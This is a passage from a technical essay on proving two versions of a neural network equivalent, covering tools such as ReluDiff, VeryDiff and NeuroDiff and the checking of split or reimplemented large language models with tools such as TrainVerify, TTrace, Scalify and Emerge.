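RVT, SymDiff and differential symbolic execution work best when an edit leaves most parts of the program unchanged, when a tool can tell which parts correspond, when one symbol can replace a pair of equivalent parts, and when both versions usually take the same branches. A neural network and its rounded copy seem ideal for regression verification because they perform the same operations in the same order, but rounding, pruning and retraining undermine all four assumptions to some degree. The articles on ReluDiff and VeryDiff don't go through these assumptions one by one, so this comparison is a later reader's interpretation.

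### Two meanings of control structure

Control structure can mean the order in which operations happen. Two networks have the same order if they have the same architecture, meaning the same number of layers with the same number of neurons in each. An ACAS Xu network, as Paulsen and colleagues describe it, has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. It multiplies by the same seven matrices in the same order whatever the input, and its rounded copy has seven matrices of the same sizes. Two versions of a program often match less closely, because a loop may run ten times in one and five in the other.

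Control structure can also mean the functions and branches that divide a program into parts, which make proofs easier. A function usually exchanges only a few values with its callers, so a tool can prove something about the function once and then ignore its code. An edit to one side of a branch can't affect inputs that take the other side, because the edited code doesn't run on them.

A network has little of this second kind of structure. In an ACAS Xu network, each neuron in the second hidden layer takes input from all 50 neurons in the first and sends its output to all 50 in the third. A change to one early weight directly affects one neuron, and through it can affect every neuron in the later layers. A tool that traces which code depends on an edit would therefore flag almost the entire network. Each ReLU is a branch, but an inactive neuron only replaces one number with zero, and the next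 layer runs either way.

However, a proof about a network can be divided. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does this with layer patterns. Each pattern specifies which neurons in a layer are active and which are inactive. Suppose every input that produces a certain pattern in the third layer also leads to a safe output. To prove that a set of inputs is safe, a tool then only has to show that they all produce the pattern, which it can do without analyzing the later layers. Dividing the proof this way saved significant time on ACAS Xu, and a tool can reuse the pattern in other proofs about the same output property.

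A layer pattern can even create a real branch. A simplified network can check the pattern halfway through and, if it holds, return the known answer without computing the remaining layers.

Layer patterns show that networks can be divided, but they are harder to use than functions, whose boundaries a programmer has already chosen. A tool has to discover a useful pattern, and that pattern covers only the inputs that produce it. The method was also designed for a single network. When two networks are compared, an input that produces the pattern in the old network might not produce it in the rounded one.

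### Small changes to every weight

When a programmer edits one function, most of the others stay identical. RVT can mark those functions as equivalent without proof if everything they call is also unchanged, and differential symbolic execution can replace unchanged blocks of code with symbols.

An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights, and rounding them to whole numbers would change nearly all of them. Converting them from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers also changes most of them, though by less than 0.05% for weights of ordinary size. Retraining can change every weight that engineers haven't frozen. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that a change to the weights can affect the constraints that make up the vast majority of the solver's problem. Differential symbolic execution would have no unchanged parts to abstract away, so it would have to analyse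 the whole network.

ReluDiff and VeryDiff avoid this problem because they don't need unchanged parts. Their update rule multiplies each weight change by the neuron's value, so thousands of tiny changes may loosen the bound less than one large change. Unlike the program methods, they can handle many changes as long as each is small. They therefore suit light rounding well, but they suit pruning less well because it removes some neurons completely.

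Teuber and colleagues measured how VeryDiff performs as the weights move further apart. They ran it with and without the differential zonotope and counted how many epsilon-equivalence problems it proved:

| Networks | How the new version was made | Proved with it | Proved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Removing 5% to 30% of the neurons | 150 | 149 |
| MNIST | Removing 5% of the neurons | 352 | 23 |
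| MNIST | Removing 21% or 51% of the weights, then retraining | 484 | 106 |

On the digit networks, the gain was 15-fold after light pruning but less than fivefold after heavier pruning and retraining. This suggests that the method still helps after retraining, but less. The comparison is rough because the two digit benchmarks use different sets of networks. On ACAS Xu, the differential zonotope added only one proof. These networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input region may have been enough on its own.

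The networks that classify rice provide a better test because Teuber and colleagues could compare many degrees of pruning and retraining. They added up the absolute differences between the weights of the two networks. When the total was below 20, the differential zonotope gave a median speedup of more than 100 times, and sometimes made proofs more than 1,000 times as fast. The speedups were smaller for totals above 100. The total grows with heavier pruning, with retraining and with the number of layers pruned, so no single pruning percentage marks the point where the method stops helping.

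### Neurons without names

A tool can easily pair functions across two versions of a program because programmers name them and usually keep the names. Hidden neurons have no names to match. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data, without a person directing how they compute their results.

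ReluDiff therefore pairs neurons by position, the first with the first and the second with the second. Paulsen and colleagues write that because the two networks have identical structures and similar behaviour, "we can easily develop a correspondence" between their neurons. This works for a rounded network because rounding leaves every neuron where it was. Identical structure and similar behaviour are not enough by themselves, as a network with two hidden neurons shows:

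```
old:  first = max(0, x),    second = max(0, -x),   output = first - second
new:  first = max(0, -x),   second = max(0, x),    output = second - first
```

Both networks output x. The new one is the old one with its two neurons and their weights swapped. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer never changes what the network computes, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, all of which give the same outputs.

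Suppose x lies between −1 and 1. A tool that analyses the two networks separately finds that each outputs a number between −1 and 1. The resulting bounds on their difference are −2 and 2, even though the true difference is always 0.

ReluDiff does worse. It pairs max(0, x) with max(0, −x), two neurons whose outputs can differ by anything from −1 to 1. The same is true of the second pair. At the output, the first neuron's weight is 1 in the old network and −1 in the new one, while the second neuron's weight is −1 in the old network and 1 in the new one. The two parts of the update rule then give:

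```
first pair:   -1 * [-1, 1]  +  (-1 - 1) * [0, 1]  =  [-3, 1]
second pair:   1 * [-1, 1]  +  (1 + 1) * [0, 1]   =  [-1, 3]
total:                                               [-4, 4]
```

The bound is now twice as wide as the one from separate analysis. The parts of this sum cancel exactly for every x, but ReluDiff has replaced them with plain ranges, which don't preserve the cancellation. VeryDiff keeps more information, but the wrong pairing also worsens its results. Its rules give a bound of −3 to 3 with the differential zonotope and −1 to 1 without it.

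If a tool instead pairs each neuron with its true counterpart, the paired neurons have the same outputs and weights. Every term in the sum is then 0, and the tool proves the networks equal in one pass.

Splitting the input range at 0 also solves the problem, without changing the pairing. For x between 0 and 1, the old first neuron outputs x and the new first neuron outputs 0. Paulsen and colleagues treat a neuron as active when its input is never negative, as in their own example of splitting, so ReluDiff can keep formulas instead of ranges:

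```
first pair:   -1 * (0 - x)  +  (-1 - 1) * x  =  -x
second pair:   1 * (x - 0)  +  (1 + 1) * 0   =   x
total:                                           0
```

The same calculation gives 0 for x between −1 and 0. Since these two ranges cover all the inputs, ReluDiff has proved the networks equal. A bad pairing therefore makes the analysis less precise, but splitting the input range can sometimes restore the precision.

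But this example is unusually easy to split, because it has one input and both neurons change phase at the same point. A neuron that computes max(0, a − b) changes phase along the diagonal a = b. A tool that divides the range of one input at a time can only approximate this diagonal with smaller and smaller boxes. An image network can have hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons, each with its own boundary, so splitting in place of the right pairing takes a lot of computation.

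Users who know which neurons correspond may have no standard way to tell a verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the language used in the main competition for neural network verifiers, can refer to only one network at a time and can't refer to hidden neurons. Joining the two networks into a product network avoids the first limit, but users still can't specify which hidden neurons correspond. CAISAR, a newer platform with a richer language, allows specifications that involve several networks.

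### Recovering the pairing

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains why it is unreliable to sort the neurons in each layer, for example by their first incoming weight, and pair them in that order. If two neurons have first weights of 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny change can reverse their order and alter every comparison that depends on it. Sorting by the neurons' constants has the same weakness.

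A better method considers all possible pairings at once. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) gives each hidden neuron a signature, which is the list of its incoming weights followed by its outgoing weights. It then looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between signatures. In the swapped example, the signatures are:

```
old first:   (1, 1)         new first:   (-1, -1)
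old second:  (-1, -1)       new second:  (1, 1)
```

Pairing by position gives a distance of 4 + 4 = 8 for each pair, or 16 in total. Pairing each neuron with its true counterpart gives 0, so the method finds the swap. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible order, which would take too long for a large layer. The networks in this study had a single hidden layer of 256 or 1,024 neurons. The problem is harder with several hidden layers because a neuron's weights follow the order of the neurons in the neighbouring layers, which may also have been shuffled.

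Even so, the original order of a deep network's hidden neurons can be recovered after shuffling. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reports tests on a five-layer network with random weights and on the well-known image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18. The researchers shuffled each network's hidden neurons without changing what the network computes, and repeated the experiment five times. Their method and an existing one called weight matching both recovered the original order perfectly on all three networks. Another method failed to recover it exactly on any of them, even at its best setting.

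These results resolve the objection about names when the new network is a shuffled copy of the old one. Every neuron in that test had an exact counterpart, but after retraining the best match may be only roughly similar, and a pruned neuron has no counterpart.

A tool can safely use an imperfect matching method. Reordering a network's neurons leaves its function unchanged, so a proof about the reordered network also holds for the original. A wrong match can make the bound too wide to prove anything, but the tool still won't accept two networks that differ by too much. RVT relies on the same principle when it tries the unrollings that CBMC suggests.

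Networks trained independently are a harder case. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) notes that two such networks can compute the same function with their neurons arranged differently. It matches neurons by behaviour instead of weights, running both networks on the same inputs and pairing neurons whose outputs rise and fall together.

A good pairing may not exist, since one network may spread over several neurons what the other computes in one. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) aligns independent networks by rotating the whole list of neuron values, which allows each value in one network to correspond to a mixture of values in the other. Aligning a network with itself left essentially no error, but aligning independent networks left an error of about 13% on inputs not used to fit the rotation. A verifier also can't simply use a rotation in place of a pairing, because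 applying max(0, x) before a rotation generally gives a different result from applying it afterwards.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to be more optimistic that neurons in independently trained networks can be paired. It calls two layers weakly aligned if multiplying one layer's values by a matrix and adding constants gives the other layer's values. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one layer is a rescaled version of a neuron in the other. The article proves that if two adjacent layers are weakly aligned and the task is hard enough in a specific sense, they are also strongly aligned.

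The theorem doesn't guarantee that real networks meet its conditions. The 13% error gives some reason to doubt that they do, although it isn't a direct test, because a rotation is more restrictive than the maps that weak alignment allows. A verifier would also have to undo the rescaling before comparing weights. For example, max(0, 2x) with an outgoing weight of 0.5 gives the same output as max(0, x) with an outgoing weight of 1, even though the weights differ.

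### Nearly equal inputs

Even with a perfect pairing, treating two corresponding layers as the same uninterpreted function U rarely helps, because it works only when both versions pass U equal arguments.

Suppose a neuron outputs 0.50 in the original network and 0.51 in the rounded one. The solver may then set U(0.50) to 0 and U(0.51) to 1,000. Rounding also changes the weights in the rest of the network, so that part isn't the same function in both versions.

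The natural replacement is a rule that nearly equal inputs give nearly equal outputs. A function has a Lipschitz bound of 3 if its outputs never differ by more than three times the difference between its inputs. For example, a neuron with 50 incoming weights of 0.06 or −0.06 can turn a difference of 0.01 in each input into a difference of 0.03 in the weighted sum. Applying max(0, x) never makes a difference larger, so the bound is still 3.

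These factors multiply from layer to layer. In an ACAS Xu network, a difference in the first hidden layer passes through six more layers to reach the outputs. If the difference is 0.01 and each of these layers has a factor of 3, the bound at the output is 0.01 × 3^6 = 7.29. If rounding adds another 0.01 in each of these layers, the bound grows to 10.93. According to Paulsen and colleagues, the scores of these networks lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a bound of 7.29 is too large to be useful. Equality doesn't have this problem, because a difference of 0 stays 0 through any number of functions.

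But this calculation describes the worst case. ReluDiff did much better on real ACAS Xu networks, usually proving that the scores differ by less than 0.05. One reason is that differences can cancel. If one neuron passes on 1.5 times a difference and another passes on −1.5 times the same difference, their sum is unaffected. A Lipschitz bound would count this as a factor of 3, while a tool that keeps formulas can cancel the terms. Fukuda and colleagues note that a difference also disappears when a neuron and its counterpart are both inactive.

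Depth still makes networks harder for the tools to check. VeryDiff's speedups were smaller with four hidden layers than with two. Teuber and colleagues suspect this is partly because each layer's over-approximation has to enclose the errors of all earlier layers, and partly because the deeper pairs had larger weight differences. They suggest that engineers who plan to check networks for equivalence make them wider instead of deeper.

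A more precise rule than a single Lipschitz bound can relate two parts that aren't even the same function. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) compares a network with a version in which polynomials replace the activation functions, the role that max(0, x) plays in a ReLU network. This kind of replacement allows a network to run on encrypted data. Let σ be the original activation function and p the polynomial, and suppose that the two networks' inputs to this step differ by d. The researchers prove a rule of this form:

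```
a*d + b_low - e   <=   p(x) - σ(x - d)   <=   a*d + b_high + e
```

Here e is the largest gap between p and σ on the same input. The numbers a, b_low and b_high come from bounds on the slope of σ. VeryDiff implements this rule.

VeryDiff's rule for activation functions resembles SymDiff's mutual summaries, but it covers only one step, while one mutual summary can cover a recursive run of any length. VeryDiff therefore has to apply the rule again for every pair of neurons, and it loses some precision each time.

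### Different phases on the same input

Equal inputs also help program methods handle branches. If all variables are equal in both versions and the conditions haven't changed, both versions must take the same branch. After rounding, a neuron whose input is close to zero can be active in one version of the network and inactive in the other.

Even if this is rare for any one neuron, it can happen somewhere in the network on most inputs. Suppose a neuron's input is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and is always 0.01 larger in the rounded network. The neuron then has different phases in the two networks on 0.5% of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons. If each behaved this way independently, at least one would have different phases on about 78% of inputs. Real neurons aren't independent, so the actual figure will differ.

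A method that matches whole paths would therefore find few exact matches. In the terms of differential symbolic execution, the two networks are very unlikely to be partition-effects equivalent, because rounding moves the boundaries between their partitions even where it barely changes the outputs.

A phase disagreement affects the outputs much less seriously than two versions of a program taking different branches. In a program, one branch might return an answer and the other might delete a file. A ReLU's output doesn't jump at zero. If a neuron receives 0.005 in one network and −0.005 in the other, it outputs 0.005 and 0, so the difference shrinks from 0.01 to 0.005. Tools for comparing networks can therefore tolerate disagreements that would cause a rule requiring both versions to take the same branch to fail.

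The main difficulty is describing precisely how two networks can disagree. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, report that the errors from ReluDiff's fixed ranges for undecided neurons can grow severely from layer to layer. Their tool instead bounds the difference between two neurons' outputs with formulas that depend on the neurons' inputs. For some undecided neurons, it also introduces a new symbol for the difference, so that it can cancel out in later layers.

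They illustrate the effect with a small network whose weights they round to whole numbers:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Analysing the networks separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff's formulas | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff's formulas and new symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Adding a symbol for every undecided neuron would be slow and can reduce the benefit, so NeuroDiff uses rules of thumb to choose which neurons get one.

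A classifier does have one step that behaves like a branch in a program. It ends by choosing the class with the highest score, and a tiny difference in the scores can change the answer to a different class.

### Different depths and distilled networks

Pruning can leave the two networks with different numbers of neurons in a layer. Tools can still compare them layer by layer if they fill the gaps with neurons that always output 0. Paulsen and Wang do this by setting all of a removed neuron's incoming weights to 0, and Teuber and colleagues add rows of zeros to the smaller layer.

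The position of these zeros matters. Suppose engineers remove the third of 100 neurons, so the 97 neurons after it each move up one place. If the tool adds the zeros at the end of the layer, it wrongly pairs the old third neuron with the old fourth, the old fourth with the old fifth, and so on, even though 99 of the neurons survived. If the tool inserts the zeros in third place, only the removed neuron lacks a real counterpart.

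A network with fewer layers than the other needs a different kind of padding. All values are zero or positive after a ReLU, so adding a layer that copies each value and applies max(0, x) again changes nothing. Someone has to decide where to put this layer, and the corresponding layer in the other network may be an ordinary one that mixes all the values together. The weights of the two layers can then be very different, so padding makes a layer-by-layer comparison possible but not necessarily precise.

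Distillation often creates this situation. Engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", which may have a different number of layers. According to *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), training compares the student's outputs with the correct labels and can also compare them with the teacher's outputs. This process does not require the student's hidden neurons to resemble the teacher's.

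That article's title takes the term refactoring from programming, where it means restructuring code without changing what it does. The comparison is loose, because distillation only encourages similar results on the training data, whereas refactoring is meant to preserve a function's results on every input. The article uses distillation to produce networks that are easier to verify.

For such pairs, a tool can compare the outputs without pairing any hidden neurons. NNEquiv splits a set of inputs wherever a neuron changes phase. On each resulting piece, it has one formula for each network's output in terms of the same inputs, so it can subtract one from the other. In the swapped example, it would find that both networks output x on each side of 0, regardless of the neurons' order.

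With this method, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the tool has to process the neurons of both networks. Teuber and colleagues still chose it over joining the networks because the joined network has much larger weight matrices and needs padding when the depths differ. That padding would cancel some of the benefit of using a smaller network.

Other methods do join the networks. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024) adds a final layer that computes the difference between their outputs. MILPEquiv instead encodes both networks and the equivalence property as an optimization problem, and can also find how far an input may vary before equivalence fails. It worked on several small examples, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64-pixel inputs and 84 ReLU neurons in total.

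The choice of tool therefore depends on how the new network was made. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the method behind ReluDiff and NeuroDiff doesn't work at all for networks with different structures. Matching structures don't guarantee useful results either. Paulsen and Wang suggest that NeuroDiff could also compare networks with the same architecture but slightly different training data. That is plausible if the second network started from the first one's weights. If the two started from different random weights, their neurons could be in unrelated orders. NeuroDiff pairs neurons by position, so it could then give very wide bounds even for networks that behave almost identically.

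## Cases in which two networks still share structure

Some updates leave large parts of a network untouched. Engineers may retrain only its last layers, or move it to different software without changing any weights. Ideas from program verification need less adaptation for these updates than for rounding or pruning. Even when two versions are not equivalent, a verifier can sometimes reuse work from the old version's proof.

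### Retraining only the last layers

Engineers often adapt a trained network by freezing its early layers and retraining only the last ones. If they retrain only the last matrix of an ACAS Xu network, 250 of its 13,000 weights change.

Frozen layers are identical in both networks, so both parts of ReluDiff's update rule, w′(v′ − v) and (w′ − w)v, are 0 in those layers. The two networks therefore pass the same values to the first retrained layer, and ReluDiff can show this without over-approximation.

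A tool can therefore skip the difference analysis for the frozen layers, much as directed incremental symbolic execution skips paths that an edit can't affect. Both networks also pass exactly the same input to these layers, which isn't the case after rounding, so the tool can replace both copies with one uninterpreted function U.

The tool still has to compute a range for each value v that U returns, because the difference at the first retrained layer is the sum of the terms (w′ − w)v. If v could be any number, the bound on that difference would be useless. The tool can compute these ranges once for both networks. Veitsman's method for programs also limits an uninterpreted function to a computed range of results.

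Suppose retraining changes each of the 50 weights leading to an output by at most 0.001, and every value v that these weights multiply lies between 0 and 1. The output then changes by at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, and no later layer can enlarge this change. If the weights change by up to 0.01, the bound is 0.5, which is half the range of an ACAS Xu score. The proof that the frozen layers agree holds in both cases, but it gives little information about outputs that retraining was meant to change.

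The position of the retrained layer matters more than the number of changed weights. The first and last matrices of an ACAS Xu network each have 250 weights, but if engineers retrain only the first, the difference passes through every later layer and the tool cannot skip any layer.

The frozen part must also be completely unchanged. Some networks contain normalization layers that store running averages of their data, and training software may update these averages even when the weights are frozen. Paulsen and colleagues tested their rule on networks in which rounding had changed most weights, so applying it to partial retraining goes beyond what they tested.

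### The same weights in different software

A large language model often exists in several implementations. The HuggingFace Transformers library provides reference versions of many models, while companies may run the same models on faster software such as vLLM. To train a model that is too large for one processor, engineers split it across many. The implementations share the same weights and intended calculation, so checking that they are equivalent resembles comparing the output of two compilers, for which Hawblitzel and colleagues used SymDiff.

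Mistakes in this kind of software are often silent, so the program keeps running but produces wrong numbers. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao et al., 2025) counted 79 bugs related to splitting models in three training systems. Developers and users of one of them, Megatron-LM, needed months of discussion to pinpoint an error in how it scaled the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

Engineers usually check a new implementation by comparing results. *AdNanny* (2026) describes how one team moved a DeepSeek model to a trainer based on Megatron. The team matched the settings of individual operations and then compared benchmark scores. The two implementations scored 88.67% and 88.43% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 86.62% and 87.26% on HumanEval, a programming test. Such close scores make a gross error unlikely, but they can't rule out a fault that affects only unusual inputs.

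The scores would probably differ a little even if both implementations were correct. Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Splitting a model across processors changes the order of many sums.

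*AutoParallel* (2026) measures the effect on training. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model for 1,000 steps with their own system and with an established trainer. Over the last 100 steps, the losses differed by 0.80% on average. Changing only how the established trainer split the model across the same 32 processors shifted its loss by 0.82%. A gap of this size is therefore not evidence of a bug, but a real bug could easily cause a gap this small and go unnoticed.

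### Testing for errors larger than rounding

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's intermediate values instead of only its final loss. It runs one training step on a single device, as the trusted reference, and the same step on the version split across devices. It then reassembles the pieces of each intermediate array from the split run and compares the array with its counterpart from the reference run.

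To decide how much difference is acceptable, TTrace runs the reference a second time with tiny random changes to the input, about the size of one rounding error. The differences between the two reference runs show how much the model amplifies rounding error at each point. If the split version differs from the reference by much more, TTrace reports a likely bug. To locate the bug, it gives each part of the model the same fresh input in both versions, so an error in one part can't spread to the next.

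In one Megatron-LM bug, the split version selected the wrong entries from the table that turns words into numbers. The loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training on the reference device, to drift by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It also detected ten other known bugs and three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. In the two bugs studied most closely, the errors were about 100 times the rounding unit, while ordinary rounding errors stayed near that unit.

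This method tests the actual floating-point calculation, including in fast low-precision formats, but it proves nothing about untested inputs. Its thresholds also rely on layers not amplifying small changes much. Jiang and colleagues prove that this is likely for transformer layers, the building blocks of most language models, when their weights are at their random starting values. They checked it experimentally for up to 128 layers.

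### Proving that a split model computes the same result

By contrast, Lu and colleagues' TrainVerify replaces floating-point numbers with exact real numbers, for which the order of additions doesn't matter. It then proves that the split version computes the same result as the original for every input.

TrainVerify compares two computation graphs. In such a graph, each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each arrow carries an array of numbers from one operation to the next. One graph describes the model on a single device. The other describes a full training step across all the processors, including the communication between them. A small multiplication could be split like this:

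```
one device:    y  = x1*w1 + x2*w2
processor A:   pA = x1*w1
processor B:   pB = x2*w2
communication: both processors receive pA + pB
```

If a programmer forgets the last step, each processor continues with only part of y. TrainVerify reads how the pieces relate to the original array from the training software that split the model. In this case, the relation is pA + pB = y. For other arrays, the pieces may be copies of the original or have to be joined end to end. These relations serve as coupling invariants, and TrainVerify doesn't have to search for them as Rêve does.

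The relations also divide the proof into stages. For each stage, TrainVerify assumes that the inputs match and uses the SMT solver Z3 to prove that the outputs match. It checks many stages in parallel and accepts the model only if every stage passes. In a small test, this reduced verification time from over 90 seconds to under 18. RVT similarly divides a program, but at function boundaries.

Even one stage can contain millions of numbers. TrainVerify therefore checks the same graph with much smaller arrays, a step that Lu and colleagues call shape reduction. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the result comes from the same formula. The entry in row i and column j uses row i of the first matrix and column j of the second:

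```
c[i,j] = a[i,1]*b[1,j] + a[i,2]*b[2,j] + ...
```

Lu and colleagues justify the smaller check by separating each operation into a formula and a rule that selects the formula's inputs. If two versions agree on one entry for all possible inputs, they must use equivalent formulas. The selection rule is affine, which means that moving one step along a row or column shifts the selected positions by the same amount each time. The first two positions along each dimension therefore determine the rule, just as two points determine a straight line, so two versions that agree at those positions agree at every position.

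The small arrays must keep enough entries to preserve the calculation. For example, the formula above needs at least two products, because with only one there would be nothing to add and a missing sum would go undetected. For operations that combine a whole list into one number, Lu and colleagues use induction to extend the result from two entries to any number. The proof does not cover an operation that treats, say, the hundredth row differently from the others. Operations without this regular form, such as picking the largest few entries of a list, need separate treatment.

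Lu and colleagues applied TrainVerify to plans for training two families of models:

| Model | Processors in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

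The verification ran on one machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Larger arrays hardly affect verification time because TrainVerify shrinks them. But more layers and processors increase it, and splitting the model into more pieces can make the solver's work grow quadratically or faster.

The models TrainVerify checks are far larger than the networks ReluDiff and VeryDiff can compare, but proving them equivalent is also much easier. TrainVerify can treat the weights as symbols because both versions of a model use the same weights. It also doesn't have to consider whether a ReLU is active, because equal inputs give equal outputs in either phase. Neither simplification applies when comparing a network with its rounded version, because rounding changes the weights and the ReLUs can then receive different inputs.

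The researchers tested TrainVerify by recreating 14 real bugs in plans for the smallest Llama model. TrainVerify rejected all 14, each within a minute. It also found three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, the system that produced the plans. In one, nnScaler divided a text between processors without dividing the table of word positions, so each processor numbered its part of the text from the beginning.

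The proof covers the plan, not the software that carries it out, so errors in low-level routines or memory management can still produce wrong results. Lu and colleagues also explicitly exclude floating-point rounding.

Another gap arises when engineers change the calculation to save time. Some systems restrict which processors may handle a piece of text, so the split model only approximately matches the original. TrainVerify lets the user replace such a step with its exact version before the proof. The proof then applies to the modified plan and doesn't bound the effect of the approximation that actually runs.

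### Rewriting one graph into the other

Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues consider an SMT solver unnecessarily heavy for this task because large parts of the two graphs are identical. In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025), they instead use rewrite rules, which replace one expression with another that always has the same value. For example, a rule may replace a + b with b + a.

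Applying rules one after another can lead to a dead end, because each replacement discards the previous expression. An e-graph avoids this by keeping all the expressions and grouping those known to be equal. If a and b are in the same group, then so are f(a) and f(b), for any function f. RVT makes the same assumption about an uninterpreted function. Two models are equivalent if their final outputs are in the same group.

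The tool Scalify divides both graphs into layers and applies the rules to each. Large models repeat nearly the same layer many times, so Scalify reuses the result for any layer it has already compared. It verified the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's software and located 17 of 19 known ones.

The Scalify paper reports that TrainVerify can take days on very large models, whereas the TrainVerify paper by Lu and colleagues reports at most nine hours. Scalify still appears much faster, but the teams used different software and plans, so the times don't give a precise speedup.

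One of the bugs in Amazon's software shows why checking the size of an array isn't enough. The code had to swap two dimensions of an array but rearranged its entries in another way. A smaller array can illustrate the difference:

```
original:             1 2 3
                      4 5 6

rows and columns      1 4        same numbers read       1 2
swapped:              2 5        into three rows:        3 4
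                      3 6                                5 6
```

Both results have three rows and two columns, so the program continues without an error, but most of the numbers are in the wrong places.

Rewriting is harder to apply to two independently developed implementations because nobody can list all the necessary rules in advance. Zhan, Xia and Hu address this in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) with Emerge, a tool that compares models in Transformers with their counterparts in vLLM and finds many of the rules automatically.

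One of their examples is GPT-2, an early language model. Both implementations multiply an array a by a matrix of weights and add constants b, but vLLM stores the matrix with its rows and columns swapped:

```
Transformers:  addmm(b, a, w1)   computes  a*w1 + b
vLLM:          linear(a, w2, b)  computes  a*transpose(w2) + b
```

Emerge first compares the stored weights and discovers that w1 is w2 with rows and columns swapped. The e-graph then merges the earlier steps automatically, since both implementations apply the same operations to equal inputs. Next, Emerge runs both models and looks for results that are nearly equal but still in different groups. Here it finds the outputs of addmm and linear, and proposes a general rule:

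```
linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)
```

Nearly equal results on one run don't prove such a rule, so Emerge checks it separately before using it. If Emerge can describe both sides of the rule precisely, it uses an SMT solver to try to prove the rule. Otherwise, it tests the rule on random inputs that meet the rule's conditions.

Emerge reported that the two implementations were equivalent for all five model families in the main test. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the checks took between 11 and 350 seconds. Emerge used 86 rules, counting a rule again for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22 passed only random tests. Many of those 22 involve attention, the central operation of a language model. vLLM performs attention in a single step that the solver can't analyze.

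An "equivalent" verdict that depends on a tested rule is therefore strong evidence but not a proof. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule lead to a wrong verdict, but acknowledge that one could. Emerge also checks only the parts of a model that run on the chosen inputs. If a model switches to a different calculation for long texts, a comparison on short texts won't reveal a difference in that calculation.

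For this reason, Emerge missed two of 13 known bugs, and it missed a third because the fault was in code outside the graph. It detected the other ten and identified the exact faulty operation in six of them. TTrace detected seven of the 13, but its developers had designed it for split training, not for comparing different libraries. Emerge also found eight new problems, all of which developers confirmed. In one, some of the faster versions of attention did not apply a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention scores.

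### Rounding needs a separate argument

Neither TrainVerify nor Emerge proves a bound on floating-point error. TrainVerify uses real numbers throughout. Emerge checks whether two implementations compute the same mathematical function, and uses its tolerance of 0.01 only to find possible matches. Such a proof would treat (1000 + 4) + 4 and 1000 + (4 + 4) as equal, even though they give different results when each step is rounded to three significant digits.

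*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on checking answers from companies' language models, notes that exact identities give no information about floating-point error. Its method therefore has two layers. The first describes the intended calculation, which stays the same however a company divides the work. The second lists the permitted ways of carrying out each step and requires a proof that all of them stay within a stated error.

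This second requirement resembles epsilon-equivalence, except that the difference comes from rounding during the calculation rather than changed weights. Until a team has a bound on that difference, it can combine a proof over real numbers with a test like TTrace. The proof rules out faults such as a missing sum, which can look like rounding, and the test checks the numbers the machines produce.

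### Reusing an old proof when the versions differ

An edit meant to change a program's output rules out an equivalence proof, but the work behind the old version's proof may still be useful. Many verifiers save time by tracking only some facts about a program. Suppose a verifier has to prove that a program never reads from a closed file. It may first ignore all variables and report a false alarm, and it then uses that alarm to add the variable isOpen to what it tracks. After several rounds, it has a list of facts, called the precision, detailed enough for the proof.

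Precision reuse, which Jakobs and Somorjai re-examined in 2026, keeps this list of facts for the next version. If the programmer has only changed the wording of a message, the verifier starts by tracking isOpen and avoids the earlier false alarms. It still analyses the whole new program, so an outdated list can't make it accept a faulty version. However, it may waste time on facts that no longer matter, and reuse saves little time when the edit requires many new ones. A successful proof shows that the new version never reads from a closed file, but not that the two versions give the same output.

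Similarly, a network verifier that uses branch and bound, the method that Fukuda and colleagues adapted for pairs of runs, produces a tree of cases with the original problem at the root. Whenever the verifier fails to prove a case, it splits that case on the phase of a neuron, so the leaves are the proved cases.

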